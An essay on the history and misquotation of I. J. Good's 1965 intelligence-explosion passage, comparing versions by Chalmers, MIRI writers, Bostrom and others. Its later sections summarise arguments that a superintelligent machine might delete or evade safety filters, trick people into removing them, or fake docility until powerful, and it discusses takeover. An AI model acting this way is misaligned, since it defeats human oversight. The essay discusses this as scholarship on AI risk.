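The first part of Good's inference is now partly observable, although no one has built an ultraintelligent machine. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI carried out with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI says that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, including to train and evaluate future models.

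These figures measure the share of the work AI does, not how much improvement results from that work. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people moved to the remaining 74%, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, unless AI also sped up the rest. Chan and colleagues judged that the gains had not yet reached the level at which progress would accelerate without more people or computers, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

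The existing estimates of r don't establish Good's conclusion either. They come from a period when people did most of the research and machines were less capable than the best researchers. Returns could rise once machines have ideas that no human would have, or fall as the remaining improvements become harder to find. Chan and colleagues expect physical limits to push r below one eventually, but can't say how capable machines would become first. To improve the estimates, they want companies to report how much of their research spending goes to people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers.

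## What was dropped, added and replaced in Good's wording

Researchers who estimate r today are testing a claim that differs from the one Good made in 1965. Later writers left out some of his words. More importantly for the argument, they also changed where the explosion starts, what the machines do, how certain the outcome is and when to expect it.

### What each version kept

The table tracks three of Good's statements: the first sentence of his paper, where he claims that human survival depends on building the machine early; the docility condition, which ends the famous paragraph; and the forecast from his conclusions.

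| Version | Quotes or paraphrases | First sentence | Docility condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Original | Yes | Yes | Ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, "more probable than not" |
| Vinge (1993) | Quotes | No | Yes | Quotes Good's |
| Chalmers (2010) | Quotes, then restates | No | No | Mentions Good's date; his own is human-level AI within centuries |
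| Muehlhauser's *BOOK DRAFT* (2011) | Quotes, then copies Chalmers's premises | No | No | Human-level AI within 150 years |
| Muehlhauser's *FAI FAQ draft* (2011) | Paraphrases | No | No | None |
| Awret (2012) | Quotes, then summarizes Chalmers | No | No | Repeats Chalmers's "within centuries" |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) | Paraphrase | No | No | Substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 |
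| Yudkowsky (2013) | Quotes, and paraphrases in the abstract | No | No | None |

All seven later versions omit Good's first sentence, and only Vinge's keeps the condition. Five writers quote the paragraph, and four of them end the quotation at the same word.

Even Vinge shortened Good a little. He ended the forecast at "the last invention that man need make", cutting Good's reason, which was that the machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. This loses little, because the reason already appears earlier in the quotation. Vinge also left out Good's next sentence, which said that this would "transform society in an unimaginable way", although it is close to Vinge's own view that nobody can foresee life after the Singularity. He then complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. He also quoted the twentieth-century forecast without comment, although he wrote in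 the same essay that he would be surprised to see greater-than-human intelligence before 2005.

The organism.earth page *All quotes from Irving John Good's* has the opposite selection of extracts from the paper. It includes the first sentence and the whole forecast, but only the clipped version of the famous paragraph.

### A lower starting point

Good's explosion starts with a machine that far surpasses every human at everything. Chalmers starts it with AI+, which need only be slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent human. In the *FAI FAQ draft*, Muehlhauser lowers the requirement further and starts with a machine that is better than people only at designing AI.

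Starting the argument with a less intelligent machine makes it easier to believe that somebody will build that machine, but harder to show that an intelligence explosion would follow, because more improvement is still needed.

Chalmers needs an assumption that Good did not need at this stage, the proportionality thesis, which holds that even a small gain in intelligence makes a machine a correspondingly better designer. If each new advance in AI design instead required a designer at least 20% more able than the last one, a machine twice as able as its makers could manage the next advance, but a machine only 10% more able could not, and the series would end with it.

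Good's high starting point secures only the first step of the explosion, though. If his ultraintelligent machine designed a successor just 10% more able than itself, the successor would fail for the same reason.

An explosion that starts lower also has further to go. Suppose that "far surpass" means ten times human intelligence, that superintelligence means a hundred times, and that each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last. Climbing from the human level to superintelligence takes 49 generations, and the first 25 come before Good's explosion begins. If each generation had an independent 2% chance of being the last, a series starting at the human level would have about a 37% chance of reaching superintelligence. A series starting at Good's point, with 24 generations to go, would have about a 62% chance.

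This doesn't make Good's prediction the more likely one overall, because human engineers still have to build the machine that his argument supposes at the start. Chalmers made reaching that level of intelligence part of the explosion itself, and stated it as a premise that readers can examine.

Muehlhauser's version also assumes a link between skill at designing AI and general intelligence. Good does not need this assumption, because his machine surpasses people at everything by definition. Muehlhauser's machine is better than people only at designing AI. For it to become vastly more intelligent than any person, its design skill must raise its general intelligence, which must then raise its design skill. Either step could fail. For example, a program might be superb at making AI systems cheaper to run but never discover how to give them better judgment. Chalmers states a similar link as a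 premise in the version of his argument that does without intelligence, but Muehlhauser leaves it unstated.

One reader of the draft noticed an ambiguity in Muehlhauser's claim that the machine could improve its own intelligence "faster and better than humans can". The reader asked whether he meant better than humans can improve human intelligence or better than they can improve the machine's. The first would be a very low standard, since people can hardly improve their own intelligence. The feedback loop requires the second, and the reader suggested wording that made this clear. The later FAQ on MIRI's website still has the ambiguous phrase.

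The end point of the explosion varies just as much. Good says only that human intelligence "would be left far behind". Chalmers defines superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. Awret, summarizing Chalmers two years later, compares the gap between superintelligence and humans to the gap between humans and ants. The choice of animal probably didn't matter for Awret's purposes, but predicting a larger gap is a stronger claim.

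### From better machines to self-improvement

Chalmers and Awret keep Good's picture of one machine designing another, while the Institute's explainers mostly replace it with machines that make themselves smarter. In the abstract of his 2013 report, Yudkowsky describes Good's thesis as the claim that a machine "could build a smarter version of itself". This wording falls between the two, since the new version might be a separate machine.

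In his reply to the science fiction story about a machine that feared for its job, Good allowed for a machine that rebuilds itself. But his main idea was that machines would design their successors. In the abstract of his paper, he wrote that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines" and declined to guess what principles they would use. Barrat writes that the first machine sets off the explosion when it "repeatedly self-improved, or simply made smarter machines", which is fairer to the whole paper than the Institute's paraphrase.

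Whether a machine improves itself or builds a better one makes some difference to Good's argument. His definition guarantees that the machine is better than people at designing machines, but not that it can alter itself. Even the best brain surgeon can't operate on their own brain. Similarly, a machine's owners might give it no way to change its own code and ask it for designs instead.

The two pictures also give people different opportunities to intervene. If each machine designs a successor, somebody or something has to build that successor and switch it on, and people could study the design in the meantime. Chalmers's proposal for a cautious explosion depends on these intervals. A program that edits itself while it runs has no natural pause, so its designers would have to build one in beforehand.

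Good required the first machine to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. This condition is also weaker if the machine rewrites itself, because the machine that people are trying to control may no longer be the one that gave the advice. If it builds a separate successor instead, the first machine is still there to consult, and its advice about controlling itself still applies.

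### How certain and how soon

Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers wrote that superintelligence would follow "absent defeaters", and Muehlhauser and Salamon gave an intelligence explosion "a good chance" once there was human-level AI. In his abstract, Yudkowsky restates Good's thesis as the claim that a machine *could* build a better version of itself and that the process *could* continue until it vastly exceeded human intelligence. This is weaker than the sentence he quotes from Good on the next page of text.

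These phrases qualify the prediction in different ways, so they don't show a steady loss of confidence. "Absent defeaters" is a condition rather than a probability. It sets aside the futures in which a war, a ban or a lack of interest stops the process, and leaves open how common those futures are. Someone who expected defeaters could be certain that an explosion would happen without them and still think an explosion unlikely. "A good chance" presumably covers every future, including those in which something stops the process.

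The phrases can even describe the same opinion. Suppose that an explosion is 90% likely if nothing interferes, and that there is a 70% chance that nothing will. Then the overall probability is 63%, which most people would call a good chance. Good's "unquestionably" is harder to reconcile with these numbers. He may have taken the absence of disasters for granted, as people do when they say that a train will arrive at noon, but "unquestionably" still means a probability higher than 90%.

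Besides softening an adverb, Chalmers adds a footnote with the principle missing from Good's step from what the machine could do to what would happen. If something has the capacity to do a thing, is sufficiently motivated and is in reasonably favorable circumstances, it will do it. Defeaters are then failures of motivation or of circumstances. Critics can therefore look for these two kinds of failure, which Good's paragraph does not identify.

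In 1965 Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built by the end of the century, 35 years later. In 2010 Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100, 90 years later, at somewhat more than half. Their confidence was about the same, but Chalmers was predicting a much less capable machine and allowed more than twice as long for it. Chalmers also writes that Good "predicts an ultraintelligent machine by 2000", leaving out Good's hedge.

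In his formal premise, Chalmers wrote only "within centuries", which is looser than his personal estimate. He explained that changing decades to centuries made the prediction "conservative rather than radical", while keeping it close enough to be interesting. He thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the steps after human-level AI, but chose decades for the same reason.

The longer timetable also gives defeaters more time to occur. In the *BOOK DRAFT*, Muehlhauser lists disasters that could count as defeaters, including supervolcanoes, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and accidents with nanotechnology. If the chance of a sufficiently bad disaster were 0.2% a year, the chance of avoiding one would be about 93% over Good's 35 years, but about 67% over the two centuries that Muehlhauser allowed. His conclusion is less vulnerable than Good's to the objection that AI is difficult,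 but the condition "absent defeaters" excludes many more possible futures over the longer period.

### Barrat's two omissions and Good's 1998 note

In *Our Final Invention*, published in October 2013, Barrat wrote that Good's paragraph rightly appears in discussions of the subject, but that two important ideas are almost always left out. These are the first sentence of the paper and the second half of the paragraph's last sentence, which states the docility condition.

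The table supports Barrat's claim, though the omissions differ in kind. The condition is part of the sentence that people quote, so a writer who leaves it out gives only part of Good's thought. The first sentence appears about two pages before the paragraph, and a writer who wants only the argument for an explosion has no particular reason to quote it. Barrat also quotes the short version first, but he ends it with an ellipsis to show that there is more, then prints the rest with the condition in italics.

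lukeprog's timeline includes a 1974 passage in which Julius Lukasiewicz turned the flat assertion in Good's first sentence into one of two possibilities. He wrote that human survival "may depend" on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine may take over and make people redundant. Good eventually moved further from the original claim than Lukasiewicz had.

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked for a biography to go with his acceptance speech. Good submitted one written in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend for some thirty years, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death.

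In the biography, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper as his words during the Cold War. Writing in the third person, he said he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'", because he thought international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He added that he thought people were lemmings.

Read literally, "depends on" in the corrected sentence means that people will not go extinct unless the machine is built early, which Good could not have known. He evidently meant that the machine would probably cause human extinction.

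Barrat calls this a U-turn, and Good did reverse his view of the machine's value. Pendleton had told Barrat that Good changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but Good does not withdraw his argument that an explosion would happen anywhere in the biography. If anything, his fear that machines would take over presupposes that they would become very capable. Barrat also includes with the change of mind the line that man will probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image", but it comes from the 1965 paper.

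The danger was also familiar to Good, who had written about the extermination of the human race in 1959. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog quotes, he imagined that people had become "redundant and ultimately extinct" while a complex society of machines carried on. If the machines were not conscious, this would be a "zombie world" with nobody there to take an interest in it. Good gave such a world a value of zero. He thought it preferable to societies in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, to which he gave a negative value. By 1998 he had come to expect human extinction, which he had long regarded as possible.

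His reason was also old. According to the same timeline, a writer named Cade argued in 1966 that the great powers would have to hand control to intelligent machines or be dominated by countries that already had. Vinge argued in 1993 that even governments in "deadly fear" of the Singularity would keep pursuing it, because if they held back someone else would get there first. It is unclear whether Good had read either of them.

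The docility condition does not appear in the note. If people can't prevent the machines from taking over, either the machines will not be docile enough to explain how to control them, or competing countries will not wait for the explanation. Good's mention of competition suggests the second. In 1998 he seems to have blamed the people racing to build the machine, whereas in 1965 he had made the outcome depend on whether the machine was docile.

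Good did not make the correction in print. In March 2005, Virginia Tech reissued three pages from the paper as a technical report, with his sentence about survival unchanged. Reprints normally reproduce the original, so this is little evidence that he had changed his mind back. But anyone who looked up the paper before October 2013 would have found only the old view. Barrat thought probably nobody but Pendleton knew of the biography, so Chalmers, Muehlhauser and Awret could hardly have mentioned it. Yudkowsky last revised his report on 13 September 2013, a few weeks before Barrat's book came out.

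### Whether the clipped version misleads

Good promised that people need never invent anything else, provided the machine would tell them how to control it. The clipped version omits this condition. Most clipped copies, like Kurzweil's epigraph, end with a full stop, which hides the cut.

Because of the cut, someone who reads the clipped passage and then several pages by a later writer on controlling the machine will naturally credit Good with the idea of the explosion and other people with the problem of control. Muehlhauser's book draft is the clearest case. He quotes Turing's expectation that machines will take control, remarks that all-powerful machines are a staple of science fiction, and then introduces Good's paragraph as one of the first serious arguments that such a scenario is likely. The last words of Good's passage, about keeping the machine under control, would have been directly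 relevant there.

Awret's introduction has a similar gap. A few pages after the clipped passage, he describes Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman intelligence with surveillance powers that would prevent a singularity or delay it until people understood how to bring it about safely. Like Good, Goertzel would rely on a machine more intelligent than people to keep machines under control, although his would restrain other machines, while Good's would explain how to restrain itself. Readers who knew Good's argument only from Awret's quotation could not have noticed the resemblance.

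Dropping the first sentence also hides that Good was urging people to build the machine. In an Institute paper about catastrophic risks, readers can easily mistake his paragraph for a warning about the machine. The Institute did keep some of the idea behind the sentence. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that an AI smarter than humans could help people eradicate diseases and avert nuclear risks, and MIRI's FAQ also lists biological weapons among the problems that a superintelligent machine would handle better than people can. According to lukeprog's timeline, the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a fuller case in 1988. Moravec admitted that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but thought people had little choice about building them, because sooner or later a deadly virus or an asteroid would arrive and only a very capable culture would survive it. The Institute's writers did not take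 up Good's word "early"; they wanted the machine to be safe before it was powerful.

There are good reasons for ending the quotation before Good's condition. The condition has no bearing on whether an explosion would happen, which was the point Chalmers and Yudkowsky quoted the paragraph to discuss. Both also told their readers that the machine could be harmful. Three pages after the quotation, Chalmers lists "an end to the human race" among the dangers, and he later discusses control at length. Yudkowsky warns in a footnote that a very rapid explosion would be neither necessarily bad nor inevitably good, since everything would depend on the AI's goals.

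The Institute's discussions of control are also better than the clause its writers might have quoted. In the FAQ, Muehlhauser considers adding filters that would block a superintelligent machine's harmful actions. He objects that the machine would treat the filters as obstacles, and that its human designers would then be competing against something far cleverer than they are. It might delete the filters, build new machines without them, or trick people into removing them. He and the Institute's other writers also point out that a machine with bad motives would benefit from faking good ones until it was powerful enough to stop.

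This last point is a serious problem for Good's condition, because a machine that was only pretending to be docile could give people advice designed to fail. A reader who saw only the full sentence might be more reassured than one who saw the clipped version followed by the FAQ.

So the shortened version misleads readers about what Good believed much more than about the danger. It keeps everything a writer needs to use it as the source of a premise. But newcomers who see it at the top of an FAQ are likely to read it as an account of his view, and it omits his main qualification.

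None of these writers explained why they ended the quotation there. They may have copied it from someone who had already shortened it, since shortened copies were circulating by 2005. There is some evidence that Muehlhauser was not trying to hide Good's concern with control. The timeline he posted as lukeprog in March 2012, the year after his book draft, includes Good's remarks on giving machines the right aims and on the difficulty of switching them off.

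Restoring the missing words does not always restore Good's meaning. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, which discusses Bostrom's work on superintelligence, includes the docility condition when it quotes Good's paragraph. But it introduces the paragraph as an account of what might happen when machines "start to boost their own intelligence", whereas Good describes machines designing other machines.

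## Did Chalmers and the Institute make the passage the standard opening?

By 2014 Good's paragraph was familiar enough for Nick Bostrom to introduce it as "oft-quoted" in his book *Superintelligence*. Chalmers and the Singularity Institute had used it many times in the preceding years. They may deserve credit for making the passage widely known, for making it the usual place to start the argument, or for making it acceptable for philosophers to cite. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

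### Who already knew it

Vinge quoted the passage in 1993, Kurzweil used it as an epigraph in 2005, and Wood opened a blog post with it in 2008, all before Chalmers spoke at the Summit. People who read about the singularity could therefore learn about Good without Chalmers. The Institute has a slightly better claim to having made the passage standard, because it was publicly crediting Good by 2007, but Kurzweil's book came earlier and probably reached far more people.

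Kurzweil was still leading people to Good long after Chalmers's paper. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) says Kurzweil acknowledged that Good had the idea first, then reproduces the clipped version of Good's passage. It calls Good "a stylish writer" and his wording "charismatic and compelling", which may explain part of the passage's success. It also describes him as a statistician who helped keep Bayesian methods alive when they were out of favor, so some readers had reasons outside philosophy to know of him.

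Small differences in wording suggest that writers copied the passage from several places. *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020), which is about AI and legal reasoning, spells "ultra-intelligent" with a hyphen, like the 2007 Slashdot item but unlike Kurzweil's epigraph. The hyphen is weak evidence by itself, since anyone retyping the passage could have added it.

*Scientists in silico?* (2017) gives better evidence of where its quotation came from. The quotation ends at the usual word, but with an ellipsis. The paper then repeats Bowden's joke about making human brains "by the usual method" and calls it perhaps the best argument against anyone ever building the machine. Good tells the same joke in his 1965 paper, for the opposite purpose, so the quotation probably came from that paper or from someone who had read more of it than the famous paragraph.

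Wikipedia may have spread the passage more widely than any of these writers, but its influence is hard to trace because people who copy a quotation from it usually cite Good's paper instead.

### What the citation counts can show

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, lists 312 citations of Good's paper. In August 2026, the Australian National University's page for Chalmers's paper showed 427, a figure from SciVal, a commercial research analysis tool. Good's paper has averaged about 5 citations a year since publication, and Chalmers's about 27.

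Both figures are lifetime totals, so they cannot show whether people cited Good more often after 2010. The two services also count different sets of publications, and both largely miss blog posts and FAQs, where the Institute did much of its explaining.

Citation totals also don't show which part of a paper was cited. Most of Good's paper is a theory of the brain, and some of its 312 citations may be to that theory. Chalmers's paper also discusses whether a person could survive being uploaded to a computer, which interests some philosophers who are not concerned with Good's argument. If the two services counted the same publications, at least 115 of the 427 works that cite Chalmers's paper do not cite Good's.

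A sharp rise in citations of Good after 2010 would not show that Chalmers and the Institute caused it, because machine learning became much more successful in the same decade and more people wrote about AI of every kind. Comparing the share of papers on intelligence explosions that cite Good before and after 2010 would be more useful, since that share would not rise just because more people were writing on the subject.

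### Where writers start the argument

Chalmers's influence is easiest to see in John Danaher's blog post of 24 December 2012, *The Singularity - Overview and Framework* (Danaher 2012). Danaher credits Vinge with popularizing the concept, Good with the "original argument" for an explosion, and Chalmers and Hutter with refining that argument. He quotes the clipped version of Good's passage and uses Chalmers's labels AI+ and AI++.

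Danaher thought Chalmers's article was both too narrow and too complex, so he divided the subject into three claims: there will be an intelligence explosion, AI+ will very probably have goals opposed to people's, and people cannot avoid creating such a machine. He starts from Good but draws much of what follows from Chalmers and the Institute. He cites Muehlhauser and Helm on the difficulty of giving a machine human values, and takes the idea of confinement, or "leakproofing", from Chalmers.

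Danaher's simplified version of the argument, though, leaves out one of Chalmers's improvements, the requirement of a minimum gain at each step. Danaher defines an explosion as a series in which every AI creates a more intelligent one, up to some limit of intelligence or resources. By that definition, a series of shrinking gains would count as an explosion even if it leveled off just above the human level.

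Danaher put the probability that AI+ would be created at about 0.75, but said he could not estimate the probability of an explosion. He found Good's argument and Chalmers's refinement of it plausible, provided that some abilities amplify themselves and that limits on intelligence or resources do not prevent an explosion. He thought even a 10% chance of an explosion would justify paying attention to it.

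Ten years later, Thorstad wrote that Good had "introduced" the hypothesis "to philosophers". This is historically doubtful, since Good was a statistician writing in a series on computing, and Chalmers said in 2010 that most of the discussion had taken place outside universities. But the remark shows that by 2022 a philosopher could treat Good's paragraph as the beginning of a philosophical debate. Thorstad opened with Good but set out to answer two later defenses, by Chalmers and Bostrom.

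Skeptics also found the passage useful because it gave them a definite claim to attack. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) quotes the clipped version as a more specific prediction than earlier talk of a singularity. It defines the singularity as the point when a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon exceeding human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Good's paragraph mentions neither self-redesign nor exponential growth.

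*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the intelligence explosion the "foundational premise" of the case that AI threatens human existence, and credits it to Good. It attributes the words "far beyond the human level in all respects" to the page with Good's paragraph, but they do not appear in the paragraph. The mistake suggests that the passage had become well known enough for people to cite it without checking the text.

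*Humanity in the Age of AI* also objects that nobody had observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good wrote. But nobody had built the machine that Good thought would cause one, so the absence of an explosion is evidence only against his forecast of when that machine would be built.

Unlike most of these later writers, Müller (2021) keeps the docility condition in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. He cites Chalmers and then quotes Good's whole sentence, so he can't have copied it from Chalmers's opening page, which leaves the condition out. Bostrom is a more likely source, because *Superintelligence* includes the condition and he and Müller had worked together on a survey of AI researchers. Müller could also have used Vinge's essay or Good's paper.

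Ord (2026) opens his discussion with Good's passage and then spells out a step he considers implicit in it, in which AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on. This resembles the series in Chalmers's proof, and Ord lists Chalmers's paper in his references. Ord calls the process "recursive self-improvement" and cites Yudkowsky for the term, which he applies both to systems that rewrite themselves and to systems that build separate successors.

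The table shows where eight of these works end their quotations.

| Work | Year | Subject | Last words quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danaher | 2012 | Philosophy of the singularity | "need ever make" |
| *The Singularity May Never Be Near* | 2016 | Doubts about the singularity | "need ever make" |
| *Scientists in silico?* | 2017 | Machines as scientists | "need ever make", then an ellipsis |
| *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* | 2020 | AI and law | "need ever make" |
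| Müller | 2021 | Ethics of AI | "under control" |
| Thorstad | 2022 | Philosophy of the singularity | "left far behind" |
| *Data Science at the Singularity* | 2023 | Data science | "need ever make" |
| Ord | 2026 | Mathematics of growth | "left far behind", then an ellipsis |

Five of the eight end the quotation at the same word as Chalmers, but Kurzweil had ended it there too, so the shared ending doesn't show which of them a writer had read. Danaher's labels are much better evidence that he drew on Chalmers.

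Thorstad and Ord end the quotation a sentence earlier, leaving out Good's claim that the machine would be the last invention people need to make. This suits their purpose, since both write about growth. It also misleads less than the usual cut, which keeps that claim but drops the condition Good attached to it.

All eight works mention Good, so they can't show how many writers on the subject start somewhere else.

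### Other places to start

Some accounts do start elsewhere. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) traces the "true origin" of the warning that AI could cause human extinction to an essay Vinge published in 1983. That is too late, because Good had raised the possibility of extermination in 1959. But the paper shows that a writer could still explain the intelligence explosion by starting with Vinge in October 2026.

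The 1983 essay also helps resolve a puzzle from the Institute's FAQ. One of Muehlhauser's readers had searched Vinge's 1993 essay for a comparison with a black hole and found none. Vinge had made one ten years earlier, when he called the coming transition as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was describing the center, though, not the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return. *Will AI kill us all* notes that Elon Musk and Sam Altman both used the event horizon as a metaphor for AI progress in 2025. Technology executives may be more familiar with such images than with Good's argument.

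Prasad (2019) makes a more ambitious challenge in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, arguing that the eighteenth-century French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet was the first to model an intelligence explosion mathematically. The argument begins with Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose n people vote on whether a statement is true, their judgments are independent, and each has the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than wrong, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as n grows. With p at 60%, a majority of 11 people is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

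Condorcet thought this process could reinforce itself. Better collective decisions would improve education, which would raise p, and health, which would increase the population and so raise n. Both changes would then improve later decisions. If a shortage of resources stopped the population from growing, better knowledge could keep the process going. Prasad calls the limit that the majority approaches "Condorcet's singularity".

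The majority's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, however, so this case resembles Hutter's chess programs, which approach perfect play without any explosion. A majority that is right 99.9% of the time is very useful, but the theorem does not imply that the voters can understand harder questions. It also requires them to judge independently, so adding more voters would not help if they had all learned from the same mistaken textbook.

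Condorcet came closer to Good in his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*. He argued that science improves education, which in turn improves science. As evidence, he observed that an ordinary person finishing school in the 1790s could know more mathematics than Newton had. He also hoped that education might improve people's mental faculties and even their physical constitution. This feedback loop of minds improving minds fits Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion school, whose core claim does not require machines, but it does not include Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines.

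Prasad can credit Condorcet with the first intelligence explosion hypothesis because Prasad defines the term broadly, as roughly any claim that accelerating knowledge and technology will radically change humanity. Prasad cites Yudkowsky's classification, which would put much of this under accelerating change, but deliberately treats these ideas together. Condorcet has a good case for priority under this broad definition, but not under Good's narrower one.

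Prasad's summary of Good also shows how much accounts of the passage had changed by 2019. In the summary, the process starts with an AI that is merely smarter than a human, as it does in Chalmers, and runs "quickly, recursively, and indefinitely". None of this is in Good's paragraph. Prasad does not cite Chalmers, but cites Kurzweil's book alongside Good's paper as the source, and also alongside the original works for von Neumann, Vinge and Moravec.

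### Becoming respectable

Chalmers's claim to have made the passage the standard opening is strongest among philosophers. Danaher observed that some people treated the singularity with "derision", and answered them by citing Chalmers's argument that it deserved serious philosophical attention. Danaher also praised the Institute for calling for serious research and, more recently, carrying it out. His remarks are direct testimony from a reader that Chalmers and the Institute had made the subject easier to defend.

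The abstract on the university's page says Chalmers's paper "encouraged philosophers of mind" to take the singularity more seriously. It calls the paper a chapter, so its wording probably comes from the 2016 reprint. Abstracts for reprints are written partly to recommend them, so this is weaker evidence than Danaher's comment.

Most philosophers took up AI much later. The early 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* says that mainstream philosophy journals used to ignore AI and computing but now publish papers on them. It estimates that more had probably appeared on the subject since early 2020 than in all earlier years. If Chalmers had been the main cause, the change would probably have come sooner. The success of AI itself, especially of language models, fits the timing better.

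Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the other main candidate. The encyclopedia lists it as the first book on its subject, and it became a New York Times bestseller. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) records endorsements from Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and Peter Thiel. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments that superintelligence was near and relied instead on surveys of experts, a method that social scientists recognize. Academics could therefore discuss Good's idea without accepting the singularity literature that had kept it in circulation.

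The Institute may still deserve some credit when people learned of Good from *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had written about the intelligence explosion with Salamon in 2011 and about the evolution of intelligence with Shulman in 2012. Thiel had spoken at the 2009 Summit.

The vocabulary changed in the direction the Institute had chosen. The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry had a section on the "singularity", whereas the revised version has one called "Superintelligence & Existential Risk". Ord complains that futurists use "singularity" with "an almost mystical undertone", and reserves the word for a mathematical quantity that goes to infinity in a finite time. Muehlhauser and Salamon had given up the word in 2011 because it had too many meanings. Later writers could easily have dropped it without their influence, but as "singularity" became less useful, Good's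 "intelligence explosion" was available to replace it.

In 2012, Hutter attributed the new enthusiasm for the singularity partly to a belief that people could build human-level machines within their lifetimes, but he added that it was hard to tell cause from effect. People who expected such machines had a reason to read Good, and reading Good could make them take the prospect more seriously.

Eric Horvitz's career shows how much attitudes changed among AI researchers. In 2009 he co-chaired the AAAI panel that reported overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion in its summary, which did not name Good. In September 2026 he co-wrote the paper in which Chan and colleagues called the possibility an urgent priority for governments. The other co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

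Their first reference is Good's paper, which they cite in their opening sentence, for the idea that AI systems would "design ever-better successors", and again in their conclusion. That phrase is closer to Good's paragraph than to the Institute's picture of a program rewriting itself. Their 92 references include nothing by Chalmers, Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Any of the three may have influenced them anyway, since people seldom cite the writer who introduced them to a passage they have known for years. But by 2026 these researchers could cite AI systems that already wrote most of the code at the companies that built them, so they did not need a philosopher's endorsement to take Good seriously.
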